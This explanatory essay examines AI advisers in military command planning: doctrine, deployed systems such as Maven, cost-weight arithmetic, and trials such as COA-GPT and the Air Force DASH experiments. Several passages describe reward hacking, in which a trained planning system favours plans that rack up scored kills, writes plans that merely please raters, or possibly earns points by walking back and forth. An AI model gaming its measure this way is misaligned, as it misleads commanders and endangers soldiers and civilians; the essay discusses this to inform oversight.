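# AI strategy recommendations in military command: the risks of deferring to them and the commander's judgement over costs

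## What an AI adviser does in a headquarters

An AI adviser is an artificial-intelligence system that recommends plans or choices to a military commander, who may accept, change or reject them. It is one kind of decision-support system, a term that covers any software that informs military decisions, for example by summarising intelligence or ranking targets and plans. Militaries have long supported decisions with mathematical models that estimate, for instance, how lethal a weapon is or how a campaign might unfold. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, have widened what vendors offer. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, found companies advertising systems that analyse intelligence, write plans and send commands to remotely piloted vehicles.

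A commander may lose soldiers, kill civilians or widen a war by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. How far to rely on an AI adviser depends a good deal on which part of the commander's work it is doing.

### The commander, the staff and the plan

US doctrine is a convenient example because the army publishes it and American systems supply much of the public evidence. In the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), command is a legal authority that one person holds over subordinates by rank or assignment. The commander's staff are officers who gather information, prepare options and advise, but do not hold the authority to decide. A commander can delegate authority over particular matters to a staff officer or a junior commander, but remains solely responsible for what the command does or fails to do. Each commander answers to the next one up, and this line of responsibility is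 called the chain of command.

Orders pass down the chain of command with the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the result wanted. Armies write it down so that when a plan fails, for example because a route is impassable, a subordinate who knows the purpose can find another way without asking.

In a hypothetical case, a brigade of several thousand soldiers has orders to capture a bridge intact by dawn so that a larger force can cross. Enemy troops hold the far bank, beside a village. The brigade's staff would plan using the military decision-making process, which The Lightning Press, a publisher of military study guides, describes as a method for understanding the mission, developing a course of action and producing an order. A course of action is one complete option for carrying out the mission, specifying who does what, where, when and with which forces.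 Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* lists the seven steps of the process in order, and AI now has some part in most of them.

1. Receive the mission. The staff collects maps, reports and guidance from higher headquarters, and software can search and summarise the pile. When US Space Command tried AI tools on its 2026 campaign order, its teams first assembled doctrine, manuals and references for the tools to work from, according to Oxford (2026), in *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*.
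2. Analyse the mission. The staff works out what the order demands, what the enemy has on the far bank and what limits apply. Systems that merge drone video, radar and written reports into a single map are most useful here.
3. Develop courses of action. The brigade might consider rushing the bridge at night, crossing upstream in boats to come at the defenders from behind, or shelling the far bank before crossing. Language models are good at producing more options of this sort. At the Space Command trial, in November 2025, four teams worked from four different strategic viewpoints and switched AI tools on the second day, so that they could compare the results. Staff members then verified what came out, a routine that one of the organisers described as "AI generated, human curated".
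4. Test them. In a wargame the staff plays out each option move by move against an enemy who replies. The US Air Force first used WarMatrix, a platform that applies AI to speed up the analysis of such games, in a two-week wargame that ended in March 2026, as Jamison (2026), in *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform*, reported. Larger changes still lie ahead, to judge by the senior Air Force official whose forecast Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, covered on 1 December.
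5. Compare them. The staff scores each option against criteria such as speed, casualties and the chance of taking the bridge intact. Forecasting an option's probability of success is among the AI uses that Probasco and colleagues collected. The criteria have to come from somewhere, and army doctrine warns that this kind of analysis needs clear ones.
6. Decide. The staff recommends and the commander chooses.
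7. Produce the order. Drafting is routine work for a language model, though an error here goes straight to the troops.

Headquarters often cut this process short. The army handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process* records that planning time is often extremely limited, in real operations and in training, and that units then omit steps. Doctrine also allows intuitive decisions, in which an experienced commander recognises a familiar pattern and settles for an acceptable plan without comparing several. An AI adviser can instead generate, test and rank options in a single answer. It can do this in the time that used to allow only an intuitive decision, but the staff then has a comparison that none of them made.

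### Descriptions, target nominations and recommended courses of action

A description of the situation covers what is there, such as eleven armoured vehicles on the far bank that are probably one company. A target nomination is a proposal that the commander consider attacking a particular object or person, such as a radar truck behind the school that a rocket battery could hit. A recommended course of action covers the whole operation, for example crossing upstream in boats at two in the morning with two battalions and keeping a third in reserve.

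Probasco and colleagues divide the field slightly differently, into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. They put both target selection and generating courses of action under planning, but it helps to separate the two because they leave the commander with different work.

A patrol or a second sensor can often check whether a description is true. Errors matter because every later plan relies on the description. A target nomination also makes a factual claim, such as that a truck is a radar, but the commander must then judge whether an attack would be legal and moral given the people nearby. The law of war's proportionality rule forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. This judgement is hard, but it concerns one object in one place.

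A recommended course of action combines prediction and judgement, which a commander needs to keep separate. Prediction is estimating what is the case or what will happen if the commander chooses an option. Judgement is deciding how much each possible result matters, and so which option is best given the predictions. Suppose a brigade would lose forty soldiers in a night rush, while shelling first would kill ten soldiers and thirty villagers. Even if those forecasts are perfect, the commander still has to decide how to weigh soldiers' deaths against villagers' deaths. A system that recommends shelling first has in effect applied a cost weight, a number for how heavily one kind of cost counts against another, even if nobody entered one, and reconnaissance cannot show whether that number is right.

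When duties conflict, the doctrine in *Mission Command* puts the mission before soldiers and soldiers before resources, but the commander must still decide how much risk a given mission justifies. If a recommendation does not show how that risk was weighed against the mission, a commander who approves the plan also approves that judgement without having seen it.

The predictions inside a course of action also tend to be the least reliable. Physical laws determine where a missile will land, but not whether the defenders will run. Probasco and colleagues point to research showing that few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, except those based on physics. CSET, the Georgetown University policy centre that issued a companion report, gives "What will the enemy do?" as an example of a question nobody can answer with complete certainty. The recommended plan therefore contains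 the forecasts that are hardest to check of any on the screen, along with a value judgement.

Probasco and colleagues found vendors promoting the same tool for situational awareness, planning and prediction. They worried that a chat interface encourages operators to treat the system as a human companion and use it for tasks it hasn't been tested on.

### What is in use in late 2026

The system with the widest reach is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to label drone imagery. Drawing on Palantir's public demonstrations, Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes a platform that takes in data from more than 150 sources, draws boxes around possible targets and proposes a weapon for each. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* adds that users can weigh response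 options in the same interface, a feature that comes close to recommending action.

The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, a period that included heavy use in the war with Iran, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). A March memo had ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a permanent line in the budget. In the memo, the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, called for "AI-enabled decision-making as the cornerstone of our strategy", according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax.

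Language models now run inside Maven and elsewhere on classified networks. Until this year the Pentagon relied on one supplier, Anthropic, for these models. The two fell out after the company insisted on contract limits covering mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department's research chief told reporters that by September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, and that Maven users were working with ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An officer who had learned how one AI adviser behaved in the spring might have been using a different one by autumn, through much the same interface.

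A separate portal for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. But access to a strong model does not guarantee useful help. One official told Vincent that twenty minutes with a commercial model at home did as much as four hours on government systems, which at the time could not connect the model to an inbox or let the official build agents (programs that carry out chains of tasks on their own).

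Tools that write whole courses of action are at an earlier stage. The best known is Thunderforge, which the company Scale AI is developing and has tried at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes agents that are intended to run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* is a sponsored advertisement, and faster planning would not show that the plans were better. The army declared in July that its Next Generation Command and Control was "ready to scale", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). This data network lets units from the single soldier up to the corps run AI applications.

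Other countries are moving in the same direction. Probasco and colleagues list a French planning tool from Thales that combines a wargame with machine learning, and a call by China's military for software to model the decisions of battalion and company commanders. On the public record, militaries using AI at large scale have so far used it mostly to describe the battlefield and nominate targets. Examples of AI recommending courses of action come mainly from trials, exercises and sales material.

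### The art of command and the science of control

The US Army's *Mission Command* distinguishes the commander's work from the work that supports it. It describes command as more art than science, because it requires judgement and "depends on actions only human beings can perform". Control, the regulation of forces to carry out the commander's intent, is more of a science. It relies on facts, measurement and analysis, such as how fast a column moves, how much fuel it burns and what a shell does to a wall. The 2019 edition no longer formally defines "art of command" and "science of control", but it still uses both terms.

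*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) applies this distinction to AI in the obvious way, stating that AI may assist with the science of control but "cannot assume the art of command".

Doctrine describes decision making as applying both art and science, and choosing a course of action takes both. A ranked list of plans combines scientific estimates, such as how long the boats need to cross, with judgements that are not science, such as how to weigh thirty villagers against forty soldiers. Defining the art as human does not show whether a machine would do it badly. Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* reports that David Kumashiro, an Air Force general, suggested in 2019 that software could hold part of a commander's intent, with commanders adjusting the parameters of their subordinates' AI advisers. Commanders would then exercise part of the art by choosing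 those parameters.

### Two positions on accepting the machine's plan

Many officers believe a commander must never accept a machine's solution without examining it. Robert Brown, a recently retired four-star general, told the same 2019 conference that leaders should neither ignore the analysis nor click "okay" on whatever plan the computer suggests. He said the analysis might make up 75 percent of a decision when the data is good, and only 25 percent in other cases.

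Wilcox and Metcalf give two main reasons for the same view. They argue that generative models predict from past patterns, while war keeps producing situations without precedent. They also argue that a person, never the machine, will brief the plan and own its consequences. The second reason holds however good models become, but the first may weaken as they improve. Their evidence, which they call anecdotal, comes from War College exercises in July 2025 with a tool built on GPT-4o, now an old model.

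The opposing view is that a commander who insists on understanding every solution will lose to one who does not. Wilcox and Metcalf cite a 2025 work by Andrew Hill and Dustin Blair, which suggests that commanders could become agents of advanced AI systems, carrying out valid strategies they cannot understand. Speed adds to the pressure to defer. Tadross and Jonker, whose company sells such systems, compare the advantage to making three chess moves for each of the opponent's.

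The two positions conflict less directly than they seem to, because a commander can examine a plan without understanding how a machine arrived at it. The brigade commander can still ask whether the boats exist, whether the current is too strong for them, and what happens to the village. The disagreement is over how much such checks can catch and whether the enemy will leave time for them.

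## Saying what a good plan is: aims, limits and the weight of each cost

To check a recommended plan, a commander needs some idea of what a good plan would be. Somebody has to decide what the operation is for, which means are off limits, and how many deaths or days of delay success is worth. If the commander leaves these questions open, an AI adviser will still rank the options, but using values that came from a developer, a staff officer or the text the model learned from.

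### Cheap predictions and the judgement they need

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) makes the economic case for taking this work seriously. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information from the data at hand, so it covers recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting a battle. The paper calls judgement "the specification of payoffs".

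Their argument draws on how demand works for goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and demand for butter rises. Machine learning has made prediction much easier, so armies will make far more predictions, and each one needs reliable data and a judgement about payoffs. Data and judgement therefore become more valuable. A staff that once forecast the results of three options overnight may soon forecast three hundred in the same time, but someone must still judge how many soldiers' lives a bridge is worth.

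Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that how much a machine can take over depends on whether data are plentiful and whether people can define the judgement in advance. Logistics and administration usually meet both conditions, and they expect full automation of many tasks there, but strategy and command meet neither. Planning has plenty of data but involves difficult judgements, so people can use AI for it if they work hard to guide and audit it. Automation is dangerous where the goal is clear but the data are poor, because a weapon with precise orders may still mistake civilians for its target. They add that war may provide neither good data nor clear judgement.

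If people can state precisely which action fits which conditions, a senior commander can make one judgement that governs thousands of cases, and authority moves up the organisation. Otherwise, whoever is using the system has to make a new judgement about each prediction. The war with Iran shows why it matters who judges and when. *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (Lindsay, Georgia Tech, 2026) describes planners using Anthropic's Claude, inside the Maven system, to sort information and decide on targets and priorities. It cites a Washington Post report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI. A list of priorities ranks some targets as worth more than others, and at that pace one list can shape a great many strikes.

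Goldfarb and Lindsay first made their case in 2020, when AI mostly meant classifiers and forecasts, and they thought it was little help with political preferences and moral values. A language model can now draft a statement of purpose, a list of limits and a set of weights. That weakens their expectation that people must do more of this work, though it doesn't affect whose preferences should count. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, points out that a state may want more power, lower costs, more influence and less uncertainty, but cannot have all of them in full. The preferences among these aims come from outside the model. He calls deciding "what is worth killing and dying for" the pinnacle of judgement in national security. A model can suggest an answer, but a commander who adopts it has still made the choice.

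### A scoring rule and an invented example

Three US Air Force officers have set out where the judgement enters a choice. DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, describe four steps: list the alternatives, define the possible results of each, estimate how likely each result is, and value the results on a common scale. They would give the first three steps to machines, with occasional human help, and keep the fourth for people. A simple version of the arithmetic fits on one line:

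score = (value of success × probability of success) − the sum of (each expected cost × its weight)

In an invented example, a division has to capture a town, and its staff offers three options. Success adds 1,000 points to an option's score, each death of a soldier or civilian subtracts 1, and each day subtracts 10.

| Option | Chance of success | Own dead | Civilian dead | Days | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
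| A | 0.80 | 120 | 60 | 2 | 600 |
| B | 0.70 | 80 | 15 | 6 | 545 |
| C | 0.60 | 30 | 40 | 21 | 320 |

Option A gets 800 points for its chance of success and loses 120, 60 and 20 points for its costs. It scores 55 points more than B. It gains 100 points over B for its better chance of success and 40 for finishing four days sooner, but loses 85 for 85 more deaths.

Any of the three options can be the best plan on the same forecasts, depending on how much weight each kind of death gets. If each civilian death counts as 3, A's score falls to 480 and B's to 515, so B wins. B overtakes A at a civilian weight of about 2.22. If the civilian weight goes back to 1 and soldiers' deaths count for more instead, B overtakes A at a weight of 2.375, and above 5.5 the winner is C, which came a distant last in the table.

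As with the plans for the bridge, a system given no explicit weights still applies some. If it ignores civilian deaths, it gives them a weight of zero, and if it adds all deaths together, it counts a soldier's death and a civilian's death equally.

Errors in the predictions can also change the result. At the original weights, A loses to B if its true chance of success is below 0.745, only five and a half percentage points under the estimate, and few forecasts of battle are that precise.

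The rule also assumes that failure scores zero, although a failed assault might leave the division worse off than if it had stayed put. It gives the hundredth death the same weight as the first, and some costs, such as escalation, are hard to score at all. A commander who rejects this arithmetic as a way of deciding can still use it to find out which weights a recommendation depends on.

DeWees and colleagues suggest a way to check whether the numbers match what a commander values. Suppose sinking an enemy aircraft carrier adds 1,000 points and losing a fighter jet subtracts 500. Then sinking one carrier without loss should seem as good as sinking two and losing two jets, because both total 1,000. If the commander strongly prefers one of these outcomes, the numbers are wrong. Many officers would probably choose to sink the second carrier, which would mean that 500 points is too large a penalty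 for losing a jet.

### The weighted decision matrix and its faults

Military staffs were scoring options long before language models existed. Their usual tool is the decision matrix, a table with a row for each course of action and a column for each criterion. The staff ranks the courses of action on each criterion, with 1 for the best, then multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight and adds up each row. The course of action with the lowest total ranks best overall.

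The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2016), a manual on how commanders and staffs work, includes a sample comparison of two options on simplicity, manoeuvre, fires, civil control and mass. Manoeuvre and mass count double, and the lower total wins. The second option wins with 10 points to the first option's 11. If civil control, the criterion closest to the welfare of the townspeople, had a weight of 3 instead of 1, the first option would win with 13 points to the second's 14.

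Ranks also don't show how far apart the options are. Here are the three invented options again, ranked using the same forecasts and equal weights for every criterion.

| Option | Success | Own dead | Civilian dead | Days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

B now comes first, although A won under the scoring rule. A's total under that rule would still be 8 if it killed 6,000 civilians instead of 60, because it already ranks third of the three options on civilian deaths and can't rank any lower.

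Officers also make mistakes with the weights, and Captain Jonathan Schropfer described two of them in the Army Chemical Review (2016). The first is giving the most important criterion the smallest weight, which staffs are tempted to do because low numbers are good by convention. In fact, a larger weight penalises an option more for doing badly on that criterion. The second is weighting one criterion so heavily that the rest stop mattering. In his example, the top criterion has a weight of 6 and the others add up to 6. One option comes first on the top criterion and the other comes first on everything else, so they tie at 18, and the staff picks the leader on the top criterion. If the top criterion had a weight of 5, the other option would win with the lower total, 16 to 17.

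To stop one criterion from deciding everything by accident, Schropfer recommends keeping the highest weight at least one below the sum of the others. But a commander may sometimes want one criterion to decide everything. Schropfer also notes that with three criteria, putting extra weight on any one of them already breaks this limit.

In its manual, the U.S. Army says the rankings and weights in the matrix may be "highly subjective" and tells planners to avoid drawing conclusions from a quantitative analysis of subjective weights. It says comparing the options criterion by criterion is probably more useful than comparing totals. The commander may accept the result of the matrix or choose another option. An AI adviser that fills in the same matrix in seconds, perhaps to two decimal places, still relies on the same subjective weights, and the extra precision may make officers less inclined to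 question them.

Under the manual, the chief of staff or executive officer makes a first estimate of the weights, and the commander adjusts or approves them. *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025), by a retired army major who taught the planning process, proposes a looser method in which planners choose an option by how much risk it removes. Risks to the mission always outweigh risks to the force, but by how much is "completely at the planner's discretion". The method leaves out anything the staff can't quantify, such as public sentiment, and has no separate category for civilian deaths. This is one author's proposal, not doctrine, but if a developer built it into an AI adviser, the planner's choice of weight would become a default setting that a commander might never see.

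The choice of criteria matters as much as their weights. In Marine Corps University's training module *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, the commander names the criteria after the staff has developed its options and before the wargame starts. The criteria include tempo, risk, logistics, political considerations and friendly casualties. Civilian casualties are not listed by name, so a staff that wanted to count them would have to do so under politics or risk.

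### When a measure replaces the aim

Nobody can directly measure an aim such as breaking the enemy's will to fight, so staffs count something that tends to change with it. Over time, they can come to treat the count as the aim.

The standard example of a misleading measure of progress is the body count in Vietnam. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, traces it to the methods that Robert McNamara, US secretary of defence from 1961 to 1968, brought from Ford. In a war where holding ground meant little, the number of enemy dead looked like a good measure of progress. Units exaggerated enemy losses and played down their own to please their superiors. The count was also a poor guide to how determined the Viet Cong were to keep fighting. Gallitelli cites a later work by General Douglas Kinnard, who found that only 2 percent of American commanders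 thought the body count an effective measure of success.

Honest reporting would have fixed only part of this problem, because even an accurate body count would have misled Washington if the Viet Cong could absorb the losses and keep fighting. Gallitelli cites the writer Jon Krakauer, who says the Pentagon went on to track insurgent deaths and completed operations in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Numbers can still be useful as evidence. Gallitelli also points to Christopher Lawrence's work on 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991, which supports using force ratios and casualty estimates to forecast results. Problems arise when officers are promoted, or a machine is rewarded, for changing such numbers.

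A trained system can make the same substitution without any wish to please a superior. Training adjusts the system to score better on a measure its developer chose. Suppose a developer trains a planning system in a simulated war and awards a point for every enemy vehicle destroyed, because the simulator can count vehicles but can't measure the enemy's will to fight. A garrison that surrenders on the first morning earns the system hardly any points. The system may therefore learn to avoid plans that bring a quick surrender and favour those that draw more vehicles into range. Computer scientists call this reward hacking. A search for bugs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the software is working as it was trained to.

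Developers commonly train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so approval may stand in for whether a plan works. If officers rate plans that nobody carries out, the model can learn to write plans that look good to officers. Some of those plans would also work, but the ratings cannot show which.

A gap in the scoring rule becomes more dangerous when a machine has more plans to search. The rule in the invented example counts only deaths during the operation, so a plan that wrecks the town's water supply and kills people a month later loses no points for those deaths. A human staff offering three options would probably not include such a plan. A system that compares ten thousand plans is much more likely to find one, and will rank it first if the plan raises the chance of success enough.

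An enemy can exploit a stand-in as well. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever opponent will try to change the problem. An enemy who learned that the planning system counted vehicles could park plywood decoys where they would draw an attack.

### Learning the weights from past choices

One reply is that commanders are bad at stating how much weight they give each cost, but their decisions reveal it. A system could study thousands of past decisions, work out the weights that best explain them and apply those, so nobody would have to put a number on a life. Economists similarly infer what shoppers value from their purchases.

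In the invented example, a single choice reveals little about the commander's reasons. Suppose a commander picks B over A. The commander may give civilian deaths a weight above 2.22, give soldiers' deaths a weight above 2.375, value taking the town at less than 450, or privately believe that A's chance of success is under 0.745. The choice gives the system the same information in all four cases, though the four commanders would disagree about the next operation.

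More choices would narrow this down if the records show what each commander expected to happen and which options were available. War rarely produces many such records. By Goldfarb and Lindsay's reasoning, learned weights should work best for frequent, similar decisions, such as allocating trucks or spare parts, and worst for rare choices about whose lives to risk.

Past choices also include mistakes. DeWees and colleagues list overconfidence, attention to sunk costs and a willingness to take risks that changes with how someone frames a choice, and warn that algorithms can show the same biases when their training data do. The weights would also reflect the incentives officers faced. A system that learned from officers' choices in Vietnam would probably have put a high value on enemy deaths, even if no one had entered that as a goal, because the officers' superiors rewarded high body counts.

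The right weights also change from one war to the next. A government fighting for its survival may accept losses that it would refuse on a peacekeeping mission, and weights averaged over both would suit neither. The U.S. Army observes that even within one planning session, judgements about relative weights often change once the staff looks closely at the options.

However, when asked to state weights, an officer who has never had to compare a day of delay with a soldier's life may give a number that means very little. Choosing between concrete cases is easier, and DeWees and colleagues recommend that developers present commanders with realistic hypothetical choices to help them refine their values. In *Fuzzy AHP Model for Courses of Action Comparison in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Ambtman build on a related technique, the analytic hierarchy process, which derives a person's weights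 from their comparisons of criteria two at a time. They add fuzzy logic to allow for uncertainty.

Learned weights are probably most defensible as a draft for the commander to review. A system could show that a commander's last twenty choices in exercises fit a civilian weight of about 2, while the commander's stated weight is 4. The commander would then decide which is right. They might conclude that the exercise choices were careless, or that the 4 was for show, but in either case they would be responsible for the weight used in the ranking.

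DeWees and colleagues would go further and fix the weights before battle, so that subordinates and perhaps autonomous machines could act on them quickly while the commander is out of reach. They believe this would reflect a leader's values better than even the most carefully written statement of intent, but they offer no trial to support that. The claim depends on whether weights chosen in advance still fit after the situation has changed, and Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that people can specify judgement in advance for complex or unusual situations. A statement of intent at least gives subordinates the purpose, and so a reason to depart from the weights.

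### What to state before asking

Under the army's manual, commanders approve a course of action and then state, in the final planning guidance, the risk they are willing to accept. That is late if an AI adviser generates, tests and ranks options in a single answer, because the ranking will already depend on some assumed level of acceptable risk. A commander who sets the weight of each cost after seeing the ranking may also be tempted to choose weights that keep the favoured option at the top. Commanders therefore need to settle four things before anyone asks the AI for options.

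The commander states the purpose first, as the result wanted rather than the measure that usually goes with it. "Open the road through the town so that supply convoys can use it" allows a negotiated withdrawal, whereas "Destroy the garrison" rules one out and makes the body count the measure of success again.

Goldfarb and Lindsay describe the commander's task as setting positive objectives and negative limits. The limits, which forbid some options outright, need separate treatment because a high enough value on success can outweigh any finite weight on a cost. At a civilian weight of 3, option A ranks first again if the value of success rises from 1,000 to 1,400. A ceiling of 50 civilian deaths rules out A however highly success is valued. The law of war also sets a limit, since an attack that breaks the proportionality rule is unlawful however well it scores.

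Weights are easiest to state as exchanges. A commander might accept one day's delay to save ten lives but not to save two. A commander who can't settle on a number can give a range, as long as the staff asks the system where in that range the recommendation changes. In the invented case, the system could reply that Option A leads up to a civilian weight of 2.22, that Option B leads above it, and that A also needs at least a 0.745 chance of success. That would be more useful to the commander than "Option A, 600 points".

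Time available includes both the time for the operation and the time for deciding on it. If the town's defenders expect reinforcements in ten days, option C is useless because it takes 21. A penalty of 10 points a day would badly understate that problem, so the deadline should be entered as a limit. The time left for deciding determines how many options are worth requesting. FM 6-0 recommends developing fewer options when planning time is short. This still applies when an adviser can easily produce fifty, because the staff has to check them. With two hours left, a commander may do better to ask for two plans that the staff can examine properly.

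## Testing whether the machine's plans work

A commander who has stated the purpose, limits and cost weights still has to find out whether an AI adviser can turn them into plans troops could carry out. Public evidence comes from a few research prototypes and a series of US Air Force experiments that began in 2025. The gains in speed are large and hard to dispute. Testers have mostly checked whether a plan was possible, and seldom whether a sensible commander would choose it, so quality is harder to judge.

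### From an order to a ranked list

A typical system takes in the order, the terrain and the known positions of both sides. A language model or a search procedure then generates candidate plans, and a simulation or a set of rules filters out those that fail. The system scores and ranks the remaining plans.

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early example from the US Army's research laboratory, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In standing instructions, the researchers told the model to assist a commander and gave it three short notes on doctrine, including a list of the forms of manoeuvre. They then entered the mission, which was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. They also gave it the coordinates of four bridges and the exact position of every unit on both sides. A real headquarters would rarely know the enemy's units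 and positions so completely.

For each plan, the model wrote a name, a short explanation and one command for every friendly unit. It could order a unit to advance to a point and fight whatever was in the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The first draft took seconds, and a user could then ask for changes in ordinary language.

The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each unit that retreated over a bridge and each friendly unit destroyed. They ran five plans from each version of the system, ten times each. On average, the version that worked from text alone outscored every earlier AI method they compared it with, and the best version came within 3.4 percent of an expert human player's score.

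COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because the model gave each unit a single order at the start, while the human player and the other systems kept adjusting during the battle. The scoring rule did little to discourage such losses. A unit that crossed a bridge, destroyed one enemy unit and died still earned a net 10 points, and civilians did not affect the score. The enemy was also easy to plan against, since its ground units defended fixed positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

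*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a current design from the US Army Cyber Institute. A squad leader draws a route and marks the enemy on the Tactical Assault Kit, a map application that US forces already use. The software sends this to a simulator, which rebuilds the scene in three dimensions on real terrain. The leader can then watch the plan play out or ask for a better one. The system searches for better plans using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives points for the results and gradually learns to repeat the actions that score well.

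Corbett tested the design with a squad of about ten soldiers attacking another of similar size in a mock village at an army training centre in California. The simulator could replay the leader's own route. To generate new plans, Corbett trained five variants on a desktop computer, each in under four hours, but none achieved the ratio of kills to losses that would count as success. The highest-scoring variant averaged 8.66 points a run without killing anyone. The only variant to record any kills averaged about one kill and 2.04 points a run, though Corbett had removed some of the points for kills and losses from its scoring.

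Corbett's explanation is that the program settled too early on a mediocre solution. Another possible explanation is the scoring. A move towards the enemy earned 0.002 points and a move away lost only 0.0008, so a squad could collect points by walking back and forth. Corbett does not report whether this happened, but if it did, it was a small case of reward hacking. The next version may start its search from the leader's own plan, which could save time but would probably also keep the machine's suggestions close to that plan.

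*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a proposed South Korean system that would automate the whole planning process. A language model would extract the tasks from the order, and other models would estimate where unseen enemy units are likely to be. The system would then play each friendly plan against the enemy's most likely plan, compare the friendly plans' chances of success, expected damage and reliability, and recommend one. The proposal has no test results yet. Park and colleagues warn that mission analysis needs more precision than any other step, because mistakes there lead to flawed plans.

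### How well language models read the order

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, the company developing the Thunderforge planning tool. Each model had to analyse ten invented crises, using ten to twelve documents for each that were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Planning experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the answers.

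The best model met 62 percent of the requirements. Models met 58 percent of the requirements that involved facts stated in a single document, but only 33 percent of those that involved judgements they had to infer. About six in ten failures were omissions. In one crisis, the documents named seven partner governments, but the model wrote only of "willing regional partners". An officer checking that brief for errors would find no false sentence, but the staff would lack the list they needed for planning.

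Models also made outright mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. A typical brief contained three to five of the wrong moves the experts had listed in advance. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably help.

These scores don't show that a model is worse than a human staff, because no human planners wrote briefs for comparison. Another language model graded the briefs. It agreed with the majority of a four-person expert panel on 78 percent of the items that had a majority, and the experts often disagreed with one another. Even so, the pattern of omissions gives a commander reason to ask what a machine's brief has left out, as well as whether its statements are true.

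### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Teams of programmers, mostly from private companies, built tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Each experiment dealt with one part of the battle managers' work.

DASH-1 tested software that helps battle managers identify which actions are possible, permissible and desirable for something on the battlefield, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. Battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then tried similar ones with the new tools. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reported that average decision time fell seven-fold with the tools. The software also produced three times as many valid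 solutions, with an error rate similar to people's. Because the unaided round came first, practice may explain some of the teams' gain in speed.

DASH-2, held in the summer of 2025, focused on choosing the best weapon for a given target. Robert Claude, a major general working on the programme, told reporters at a conference that September that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the machines ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The machines were about 400 times faster per plan.

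Claude added that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and that the errors were subtle. He gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A plan might call for an infrared-guided weapon even though clouds would block its sensor. An officer who knew the weapon but not the forecast could easily approve that plan.

The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more favourable and describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts could be true if the people also made many mistakes, but the release gives no error rate for them. It does report that one change to an algorithm would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent, so about three in ten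 of that tool's recommendations were invalid as tested.

Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. A staff would need some other way to filter them, and an automatic filter that also failed to account for clouds would let the same errors through.

DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The tools now had to generate whole sequences of actions, including routes, refuelling and supporting aircraft. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the options people produced. The tools took less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes.

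In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, gave several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately given participants problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of reading beforehand, but the people forgot or misremembered much of it when they needed it. The data were unclassified approximations of what the operators normally used.

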